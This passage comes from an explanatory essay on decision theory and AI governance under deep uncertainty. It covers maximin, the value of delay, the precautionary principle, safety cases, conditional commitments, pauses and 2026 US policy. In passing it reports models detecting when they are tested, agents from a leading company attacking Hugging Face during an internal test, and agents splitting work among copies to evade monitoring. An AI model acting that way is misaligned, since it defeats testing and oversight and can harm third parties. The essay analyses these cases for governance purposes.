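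Experts haven't agreed on which of these rules to use for catastrophes. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes this as a practical problem in the United States, where a White House office has to approve every significant regulation after reviewing its cost-benefit analysis. Such analyses work much less well when nobody can estimate the probabilities with reasonable confidence.

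### What delay achieves

In the example so far, delay prevents most of the harm. Suppose instead that a less careful rival builds the same technology while the company waits, so that delay also leads to −1,000 if the technology isn't safe.

| Rule | Delay prevents most of the harm | A rival builds it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Delay if the danger is above 0.22% | Proceed |
| Maximin | Delay | Tie |
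| Minimax regret | Delay | Proceed |
| Maxmin expected utility, 0.01% to 5% | Delay | Proceed |
| Maxmin expected utility, 0.01% to 0.1% | Proceed | Proceed |

Changing one number has reversed most of the answers, although the technology is just as dangerous as before. Proceeding is now never worse than delaying, and is two units better if the technology is safe. Maximin gives a tie because both options have the same worst result.

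In practice a government can't be sure what a rival will do. If the rival might build the technology, the danger has to be higher before delay is worthwhile.

| Chance that the rival builds it anyway | Danger above which delay has the higher expected utility |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.22% |
| 50% | 0.44% |
| 90% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 18% |

Two people might therefore agree that the danger is 1% and still disagree about delay, because one thinks the rival will probably wait and the other is nearly certain that it won't. Evidence about how dangerous AGI is can't settle their disagreement.

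In the table, the technology is equally dangerous whoever builds it. If the rival's carelessness makes it more dangerous, delay can be much worse than proceeding. Suppose the danger is 1% if the careful company builds it and 3% if the rival does. Proceeding is then worth −0.1, while delaying is worth about −22 if the rival is certain to go ahead. But the careful company has an obvious motive to exaggerate the rival's carelessness. It might also be wrong about what the rival would do, since the rival may be hurrying only because the company is. If each would stop provided the other did, a joint delay could prevent most of the harm.

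### Plans that work well enough

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out a method now called robust decision making. Analysts look for a plan that does reasonably well under a wide range of assumptions, instead of agreeing on the probabilities and looking for the best plan. A computer tests each plan under thousands of combinations of assumptions, and the analysts study the combinations where a promising plan does badly. They then change the plan to deal with those cases and test it again.

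Lempert and his colleagues tried this on a simple model of economic growth and pollution during the twenty-first century. Plans that set a target and let governments adjust it if it became too expensive did better than plans that fixed one policy in advance, which tended to fail in some futures.

An analyst could test the government's two options on every combination of a danger between 0.01% and 5% and a 0% to 100% chance that the rival goes ahead. If the technology is equally dangerous whoever builds it, delaying is never more than about 2 units worse on average than proceeding, whereas proceeding can be 43 units worse than delaying. Delay is therefore more robust, though it is the worse choice when the rival is sure to go ahead. The analyst might improve it by adding monitoring of the rival and a promise to end the delay if the rival starts building.

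A plan that does well in 90% of the computer's runs doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of success. The analysts chose which assumptions to try, and they may have tried too many that suit the plan. The runs also leave out any possibility that nobody put into the model.

### The value of waiting

Delay may also let people learn something. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that the chance to learn is a reason to postpone a decision that can't be undone, even for someone who cares only about average results.

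Suppose a council can flood a valley to make a reservoir worth £10 million. There is a 50% chance that the valley contains a rare plant worth £16 million, which the flood would destroy. Flooding the valley is then worth £2 million on average, so a council that had to make a final decision today should do it. But if botanists can search the valley this year, and a year's delay lowers the value of the reservoir to £9 million, the council should wait. It will flood the valley only if the plant isn't there, so it has a 50% chance of gaining £9 million, which is worth £4.5 million on average.

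If the council could drain the reservoir and bring the plant back, it would have much less reason to wait. Waiting would be pointless if the botanists could not recognise the plant, because the council would face the same choice a year later with a less valuable reservoir.

The value of delaying AI therefore depends on how much people would learn from the delay. Suppose that building now yields +10 if the technology is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous. Developers who wait can run a safety test first. If the test detects a danger, they cancel the project and the result is 0. If it doesn't, they build, and the result is +8 if the technology is safe and −1,000 if the test missed a danger. With a test that detects every danger, waiting is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above about 0.2%. That threshold rises to about 0.4% if the test detects half of the dangers, and to about 2%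 if it detects one in ten. If the test detects none, waiting is never worthwhile. The delay then has the same effect as one during which a rival goes ahead, since people get the same technology with the same danger, only later.

People can learn some things about AGI only by building it, so a delay alone won't reveal them. People would learn more from a delay if researchers used it to study weaker systems or develop the tests they lack, and less if the only people able to do that work left for other jobs when building stopped.

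The value of waiting can also be an argument against regulation. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, points out that people often learn enough to turn uncertainty into risk with known odds, so regulators may want to wait. US government guidance in force until 2023 suggested considering delay when data were missing. But Sunstein warns that waiting can lead to many deaths, as in a pandemic, and that regulators who lack information usually can't calculate how much harm waiting will do.

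A company that opposes a new law and a campaigner who opposes AGI can both ask for more time to study the matter. Arrow and Fisher's argument is a reason to postpone whichever step is harder to undo. A parliament can repeal a law in a few months, but people who lose control of an AGI might never regain it. But postponing AGI can also do permanent harm, because a patient who dies during the delay can't benefit from a drug that AI would have helped to discover.

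### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a rule in environmental law for acting before the evidence is complete. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, reported that versions of it appeared in at least 14 international documents. The versions differ greatly in strength.

The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version of the precautionary principle, under which governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This rules out one bad argument for doing nothing, but leaves open how much a government should spend and how likely the damage has to be. Hardly anyone would object to it as a principle for AI, because even someone who puts the risk at one in a million can accept that certainty isn't necessary before taking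 a cheap precaution.

The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, states a stronger version of the precautionary principle. It calls for precautions when an activity raises a threat of harm, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponents. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* adds that this strong version isn't limited to threats of serious or irreversible damage.

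Sunstein objects that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk of harm. A government that allows a genetically modified crop takes a risk with health and the environment. If it bans the crop, people who would have eaten it may go hungry. He thinks people overlook this because they concentrate on some dangers and miss others. For example, they tend to dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and to assume that nature is harmless. They also worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, such as a plane crash rather than a heat wave.

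In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs replies that the principle is a rule about who has to produce the evidence, and doesn't require anyone to eliminate all risk or ignore trade-offs. A company that knows it will have to show its product is safe has a reason to study the dangers before anybody gets hurt.

This reading avoids the paralysis, because only the company has to prove anything. But somebody still has to decide how much proof is enough, and that decision matters as much as who has to provide the proof. If an AI company had to rule out catastrophe completely, the principle would effectively ban AGI for as long as the present uncertainty lasted. If the company only had to produce better evidence than its critics, it might get permission while the risk was still 40%.

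### When to plan for the worst

In his 2024 article, Sunstein offered a qualified defence of maximin for some cases of Knightian uncertainty, building on the work of the philosophers John Rawls and Stephen Gardiner. Rawls thought the rule suited situations where people can't assign reliable probabilities, care little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst results of the other options.

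In Gardiner's example, one option leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and the other to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, it seems foolish to risk being shot for another $50. Gardiner added that the threat has to be realistic, since otherwise people would have to guard against anything anyone could imagine. But as Sunstein noticed, someone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already made a rough judgment of its probability.

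A common objection to maximin is that only an infinitely cautious person would follow it, since it would mean giving up a 99.9999% chance of a wonderful life to avoid a tiny chance of a terrible one. Sunstein answers that this example gives the odds, so it isn't a case of Knightian uncertainty. Some economists reply that anyone who acts is betting at some odds. Sunstein says his two Labradors do this too when they react to cars and strange noises, but nobody would base a policy on the dogs' judgments about risk.

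He takes the drawbacks of maximin more seriously. A society facing 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability could spend everything it has on preventing the first few and have nothing left to address a serious harm with a 90% chance of happening. Preventing the worst outcomes from AI might also mean giving up enormous gains in health and wealth. He therefore thinks the rule makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case than the other, the possible gains are fairly similar, and following the rule doesn't mean giving up too much.

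A moderate delay fits those conditions better than a permanent ban does. In the original example, delay gives up two of the ten units of benefit if the technology is safe and avoids a loss of 900 if it isn't. A permanent ban would give up all the benefits, since its result is 0 either way. Maximin would still favour the ban, because the worst result under delay is −100. By expected utility, the ban beats delay only if the probability of danger is above about 7%.

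Sunstein also accepts that regulators are rarely completely ignorant of the odds. They may be able to say that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1% and 5%. Sometimes they can decide without knowing even that much. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having wherever in that range the benefits fall. When only part of the range would justify a rule, he thinks somebody has to make a judgment that decision theory can't supply. He is willing to accept that people may end up taking too many precautions against a real chance of catastrophe.

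### Pascal's mugging

Sceptics sometimes compare worries about AI to Pascal's mugging. In a 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him many times over.

Suppose a stranger asks a woman for £10 and promises to use it to save 100 trillion lives in another universe. She thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that he will. The expected benefit is then 100 lives, which easily justifies giving him £10. If she lowers her estimate to one in a quadrillion, he can restore the expected benefit by promising to save 1,000 times as many lives. An expected-utility maximiser will have to pay unless the value she places on saving lives has an upper limit, or her estimate falls at least as fast as the promise grows.

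Maximin doesn't help. If the stranger threatens to kill everyone unless he gets the £10, a person who considers only the worst case has to pay, however unlikely the threat is. Under maxmin expected utility, the victim can refuse if her set of probabilities excludes high values for the threat, but then she has to decide which values to exclude.

One response is to ignore any probability below some limit, such as one in a billion. This justifies refusing the mugger, but it fails when small risks accumulate. If companies ran 100 million independent experiments that each had a one in a billion chance of destroying the world, the total risk would be nearly 10%. Another response is that the opposite possibility is just as likely, as with the dropped pencil. Perhaps another stranger would save just as many lives, but only if one had refused to pay the first.

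Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is far too high for these puzzles to arise. At that probability, the expected loss is about 30 million lives, counting only people now alive. Someone who thinks the probability is one in a trillion can reasonably complain of being mugged if a campaigner responds by adding trillions of future people. But that complaint depends on his estimate, which he has to defend like any other.

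A particular precaution can resemble a Pascal's mugging even if the danger is real. Suppose the risk is 1%, and somebody claims that a conference on AI safety would reduce it by a thousandth. That would save 80,000 lives on average, which would justify a very expensive conference. But the thousandth may be an unsupported guess, so the organisers should explain how the conference would reduce the risk.

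### Outcomes missing from the table

All the rules for the government's decision start from a table whose columns list what might happen. Under unawareness, some columns are missing, so nobody can apply the rules as written. The worst result in the table may not be the worst that could happen, so maximin might lead the government to choose the more dangerous option. The government also can't calculate its regret over an outcome it hasn't thought of, or multiply that outcome's value by a probability.

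Carpenter and colleagues describe a version of this problem in economists' models of how to tax or regulate a transformative technology. In one model, the best policy depends on whether the damage would exceed certain thresholds, so somebody has to estimate the damage before it happens. The researchers ask how anyone could estimate harms that nobody has yet described.

The obvious fix is to add a column for "something nobody has thought of". The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discuss such outcomes in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021). People can have some idea of how likely such an outcome is, for instance from how often similar projects have surprised them, but it is much harder to say how good or bad it would be. Suppose the government puts the known danger at 0.1%, which makes proceeding better by about 1.1 units. If there is also a 1% chance of a surprise, and delay would turn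 out at least 110 units better in that case, delay becomes the better choice. If the surprise would be equally bad either way, proceeding remains the better choice, and nobody can look up which assumption is right.

Discovering a new possibility can also change what people should think of the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson disagree with theorists who have suggested that the relative probabilities of the old outcomes should stay the same when a new one is added. In one of their examples, a person sees his partner going into his best friend's house after she said she was working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Then someone points out that they might be planning a surprise party. This new possibility also makes it more likely than before that the two are just good friends. In the same way, a new idea about how AI systems might cooperate could change how dangerous several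 familiar scenarios seem.

The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin argue that people who have often met unpleasant surprises can infer that there will be more, even though they can't say what. In such conditions, they argue, it can be better to rule out options that are especially open to bad surprises than to maximise expected utility over an incomplete list of possibilities. They regard this as a way to make sense of the precautionary principle.

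To use their rule, the government has to judge which option is more open to bad surprises. Building a machine more capable than any person seems a strong candidate, because it could do so many things and there is so little experience of anything similar. But a country that holds back from AI may face bad surprises too, as Cowen argued. Good surprises also count, and a new technology may bring more of those than anyone has listed. A government that can't tell which option has the worse surprises can still compare how well it could respond under each, by asking whether it would notice a bad surprise in time and could still change course.

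## What has been proposed for governing AI under this uncertainty?

Governments have to decide how much evidence of a risk to wait for before acting. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the evidence dilemma. Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Waiting may not produce conclusive data either. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often detect when they are being tested.

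*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but does not consider it viable to wait for proof when the harm could be severe. As a compromise, it proposes preparing now for some dangers and deferring others until there is more evidence about the AI abilities they depend on. It expects people to foresee the deferred dangers, provided that safety research speeds up too. That expectation is reasonable for dangers someone has already identified, but nobody will be watching for dangers that no one has thought of.

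### Who has to prove what

Suppose regulators investigate 100 AI models, of which 10 are dangerous. They correctly classify half of the dangerous models and half of the safe ones, and can't tell about the other 50. If developers have to prove safety, the regulators block all 50 unclear models. No dangerous model is released, but people lose the use of 45 safe ones. If critics have to prove danger, the regulators allow all 50, including five dangerous ones.

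The burden of proof determines how unclear cases are treated, so it matters most when evidence is poor. Whether five dangerous models are too many depends on how much harm they could do. With a new technology, even a clear finding of safety may be wrong, because the danger may arise in a way that nobody investigated.

Bengio and colleagues found that most AI risk management is voluntary. California, New York and the European Union have started to require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but they don't require proof that the plans work. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on what a model can do.

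The main proposals put the burden on different people, and each one works only if somebody can find out certain things.

| Proposal | Who has to act or prove something | What somebody has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional commitments | A developer whose model reaches a threshold | Which abilities are dangerous, and whether a model has them |
| Safety cases | A developer that wants to train or release a model | Enough about the system and its use to argue that it is safe |
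| Risk modelling and underwriting | Developers, auditors and insurers | Most of the ways harm could happen, and roughly how likely they are |
| A pause or a slower pace | Anyone who wants to go faster | Whether others are holding back, and when to continue |
| Resilience | Governments and organisations that AI might harm | Which defences help against many kinds of harm |
| Few restrictions | Anyone who wants to restrict AI | Whether holding back would do more harm than going ahead |

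### Promises made in advance

In a conditional commitment, a developer decides how to respond to a danger before there is evidence of it. The developer promises to apply stricter safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons, if a model reaches a capability threshold. People can support this promise without agreeing on how likely the danger is. A sceptic, for example, can support it because he expects that no model will ever reach the threshold.

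METR suggested policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic adopted one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that now have one. Anthropic hoped its policy would make its staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that rivals would copy it. It also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act. The policy described the safeguards for the lower levels in detail but left those for the higher levels largely undefined, because Anthropic could not yet say what models several generations away would need.

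Some of this worked. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop more accurate filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Companies have therefore kept some of these promises, at least when doing so was not too burdensome. It is much harder to find out whether the safeguards have stopped an attack, because would-be attackers who give up are unlikely to report it.

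Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, before it reached the higher levels. Tests could no longer show whether the risk from its models was low or high, so it had only a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

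The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now sets itself nonbinding public goals and publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

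Anthropic points out that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so loosely that they were easy to meet. It deserves some credit for admitting the problem instead. But a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes expensive gives the public little protection in the cases that matter most.

A threshold can also cover only abilities that somebody has thought of. Testing a single agent, for instance, would not have revealed what hundreds of agents did together in the attack on Hugging Face.

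### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer more directly. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to order medicines. Its developer might argue that the system won't give patients a harmful dose, because a pharmacist checks every order and separate software blocks any dose above a limit. The developer would need evidence that pharmacists notice mistakes at the end of a night shift, and that the AI can't change the limit. A critic can challenge each step, which is harder when a company says only that its system passed its tests.

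Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. No platform in British waters has had a disaster on that scale since, although companies also changed their equipment and training. The method can also fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

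In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. Requiring it this early makes sense because a rule that applies only at release comes too late for harm that happens inside the company, as in the attack on Hugging Face. But the developer would have to argue that a model was safe before training was finished. If further training gave the model an unexpected ability, the safety case would not cover it.

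Touzet and colleagues warn that safety cases are no substitute for working out how harm could happen, because the people who write them don't try to cover every scenario. A developer may answer every objection raised and still miss an important one that nobody has thought of.

### Listing and pricing disasters

Touzet and colleagues would start with risk modelling, which means mapping the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. They point out that a test score measures only what a model can do. To estimate risk from that score, an analyst also needs to know who might misuse the model, whom they might target, and what obstacles they would face.

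Engineers have used fault trees to estimate the risk of nuclear reactor accidents since the 1970s. An analyst starts with the accident, such as a loss of cooling, and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a reactor loses cooling if both its pumps fail or if a pipe bursts. Each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a year, so if they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1 in 10,000. A burst pipe adds 1 in 20,000, for a total of 1.5 in 10,000. But if both pumps run off one power line, and the line has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year, the true figure is nearly eight times as high. An analyst who left out the power line would greatly underestimate the risk, even if the rest of the calculation were correct.

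The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study of this kind in 1975. That year, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to cables that served several safety systems. The operators still cooled the reactors, and engineers could add fires to later fault trees.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the classical method assumes people can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. This is a poor assumption for AI systems that do many kinds of work in open-ended settings. The European Union's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but the paper says there is no agreement on what that is.

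Carpenter and colleagues propose pairing scenario writers with insurance underwriters to lengthen the list. Their precedent is the terrorism insurance exercise about a car bomb in Atlanta, which specified the street corner, the weight of explosive and the wind direction. They want teams to write AI scenarios in this much detail, underwriters to estimate how often each might happen and what it would cost, and both groups to repeat the exercise regularly. They recommend keeping the groups independent, because a team that had spent months on a vivid story might persuade the underwriters to set its probability too high.

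In the simplest version of their model, disasters arrive at random and each causes a random loss. If they arrive at an average rate of r a year and the average loss is m, then

expected loss per year = r × m

Suppose the underwriters expect a disaster from their list once in 200 years, at an average cost of $400 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion a year. If the teams have missed a disaster that would happen once in 1,000 years and cost $10 trillion, it adds $10 billion a year to the expected loss, five times as much as everything on the list.

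Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method can't eliminate this problem, but they hope the problem will shrink as scenarios accumulate. They also hope the method will restrain pessimists, since a story that sounds frightening in outline may look implausible once someone has to fill in the steps. The terrorism exercise shows that insurers can price an event that has never happened, but not that the price is right. Insurers also have no reason to set aside money for a disaster that would leave nobody to make a claim.

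Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand. They studied five fields, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that all five combine estimated probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. Nobody can give such guarantees for today's AI models, so Touzet and colleagues want more research into systems that developers can prove safe.

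### Testing the people who decide

A company in a hurry could use an AI model to write a safety case that looks convincing but that nobody at the company understands. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose checking whether people at the company understand the safety case, as well as the document itself.

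Under their method, the person in charge has to show that she understands the decision, how people have framed it, the system in its surroundings and the argument for its safety. She has to explain these things, reason about them, make predictions, challenge them and revise her view. If she says that monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent, for instance, an examiner might ask what would happen if the agent split its work among 50 copies. She also writes down what she doesn't understand and whether it matters.

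Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company that wanted an AI agent to write software for robots that work beside people. The safety argument relied partly on shutting the agent down if it misbehaved. When they worked through this claim, they came across the problem of code already in robots the company had sold. They also applied the method to the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the stakes and the uncertainty are far greater.

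They found the method usable in both cases and say it improved the engineering as well as the paperwork. But they haven't yet given the tests to any decision-makers, so there is no evidence that people who pass would make better decisions. A person can also understand everything she is shown and still not know what is missing. Her written list of gaps helps a little, because an official who sees that nobody can explain how a system works has a reason to refuse it without imagining a particular disaster.

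### Slowing down and stopping

Geoffrey Irving wants a pause because he thinks people won't know the answers to the most important questions about AI until it is too late. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes a similar view from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects superintelligence built with current methods and understanding to go "catastrophically wrong".

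Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a milder proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic promised to take the first of these steps on its own. Development would continue under his plan, but slowly enough for safeguards to keep up. The plan therefore depends on people being able to learn what they need between one generation of models and the next, and Irving doubts they will do so in time.

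Unlike thresholds and safety cases, a pause holds off dangers from new models whether or not anyone has thought of them. But a pause is hard to end, because people who stopped over what they might have missed can't easily say what evidence would justify starting again. Slowing development instead gives people more time to notice surprises in weaker systems, but it wouldn't help with a danger that first appeared in a system already powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

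A pause also requires everyone who could build the technology to take part. If five developers each had a 90% chance of honouring a pause, and decided independently, the chance that all five would honour it would be only 59%.

Short pauses have happened. Biologists held off some recombinant DNA experiments for several months from 1974, though hardly any money was at stake. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, while it strengthened its safeguards. The company restarted the run on 28 August. This shows that a leading company can survive a short pause, but it is weak evidence about a pause that lasts for years and binds its rivals.

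Some researchers favour slowing down without expecting a bad outcome. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. Almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, while 29% expected AI to be bad for humanity in the long run. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same survey, says more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Even if the respondents were a random sample, each figure could easily be off by nine or ten percentage points.

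### Preparing to recover

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better at coping with harm than restrict AI. Governments and companies can fix weak software, keep backups, protect people who report problems and train officials to understand the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that strict limits on who may build AI would leave a few companies in control of it, so that one failure could affect everybody.

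This approach depends less than most on foreseeing the danger. In 2017 the malicious software NotPetya wiped computers at the shipping company Maersk, including nearly all the servers that recorded who could use its network. One copy of those records survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected its server before the attack, and Maersk rebuilt its network from that copy. Nobody at the company had predicted NotPetya, but a planned backup would have allowed the same recovery.

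But backups help only if people survive to restore them. Resilience is therefore a good answer to harms that arrive gradually or leave most of society working, but a poor one to a catastrophe that is over before people can respond. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such a catastrophe speculative, so their preference for resilience over restriction depends on a judgment about a risk that nobody can measure. The two approaches are compatible, so someone who supports a pause can also support better backups.

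### The case against restraint

President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he is concerned that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In October he set up a "Super Intelligence Force", whose stated purpose is to ensure that America continues to lead the world in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). The vice president has said that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The Justice Department has its own task force, which will advise on rules that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation" (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

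The argument about China is serious because a delay achieves little if a rival builds the same technology anyway. But it assumes that China would not slow down too, and that losing the lead would be worse than whatever might go wrong in a hurry. Both assumptions are hard to support when so much about the technology is unknown. Being ahead may let Americans discover a surprise first, but it doesn't protect them from one, as when a leading American company's agents attacked Hugging Face.

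Others oppose restrictions for different reasons. TVW reports that some sceptics think talk of doomsday distracts from the harm AI is already doing, and could produce rules that favour the largest companies. LeCun considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because he expects AI to control what information people see. Centralized control could itself do lasting damage, so anyone who designs a licence or a pause should ask who would hold the power it creates.

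The administration asks companies to take some precautions. It has arranged for intelligence agencies to examine new models before release if the developers agree, but it has also tried to limit regulation by the states. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the new Super Intelligence Force has told AI companies to report incidents.

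On 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date. The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. This is a sensible target because such controls may also block dangers that nobody has listed. But each company will choose its own auditor, and nobody can say yet whether the accord has made anything safer, since every deadline is still ahead.

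The political situation may change in 2027. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, and that about eight in ten consider it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that House members from both parties formed a group on AI safety that plans to help write new laws.

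In Congress, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it overrides state AI laws only where they are weaker and requires companies to report more safety incidents. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk. That power alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during an internal test. Trahan's bill would cover more of what happens inside companies, because it would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.
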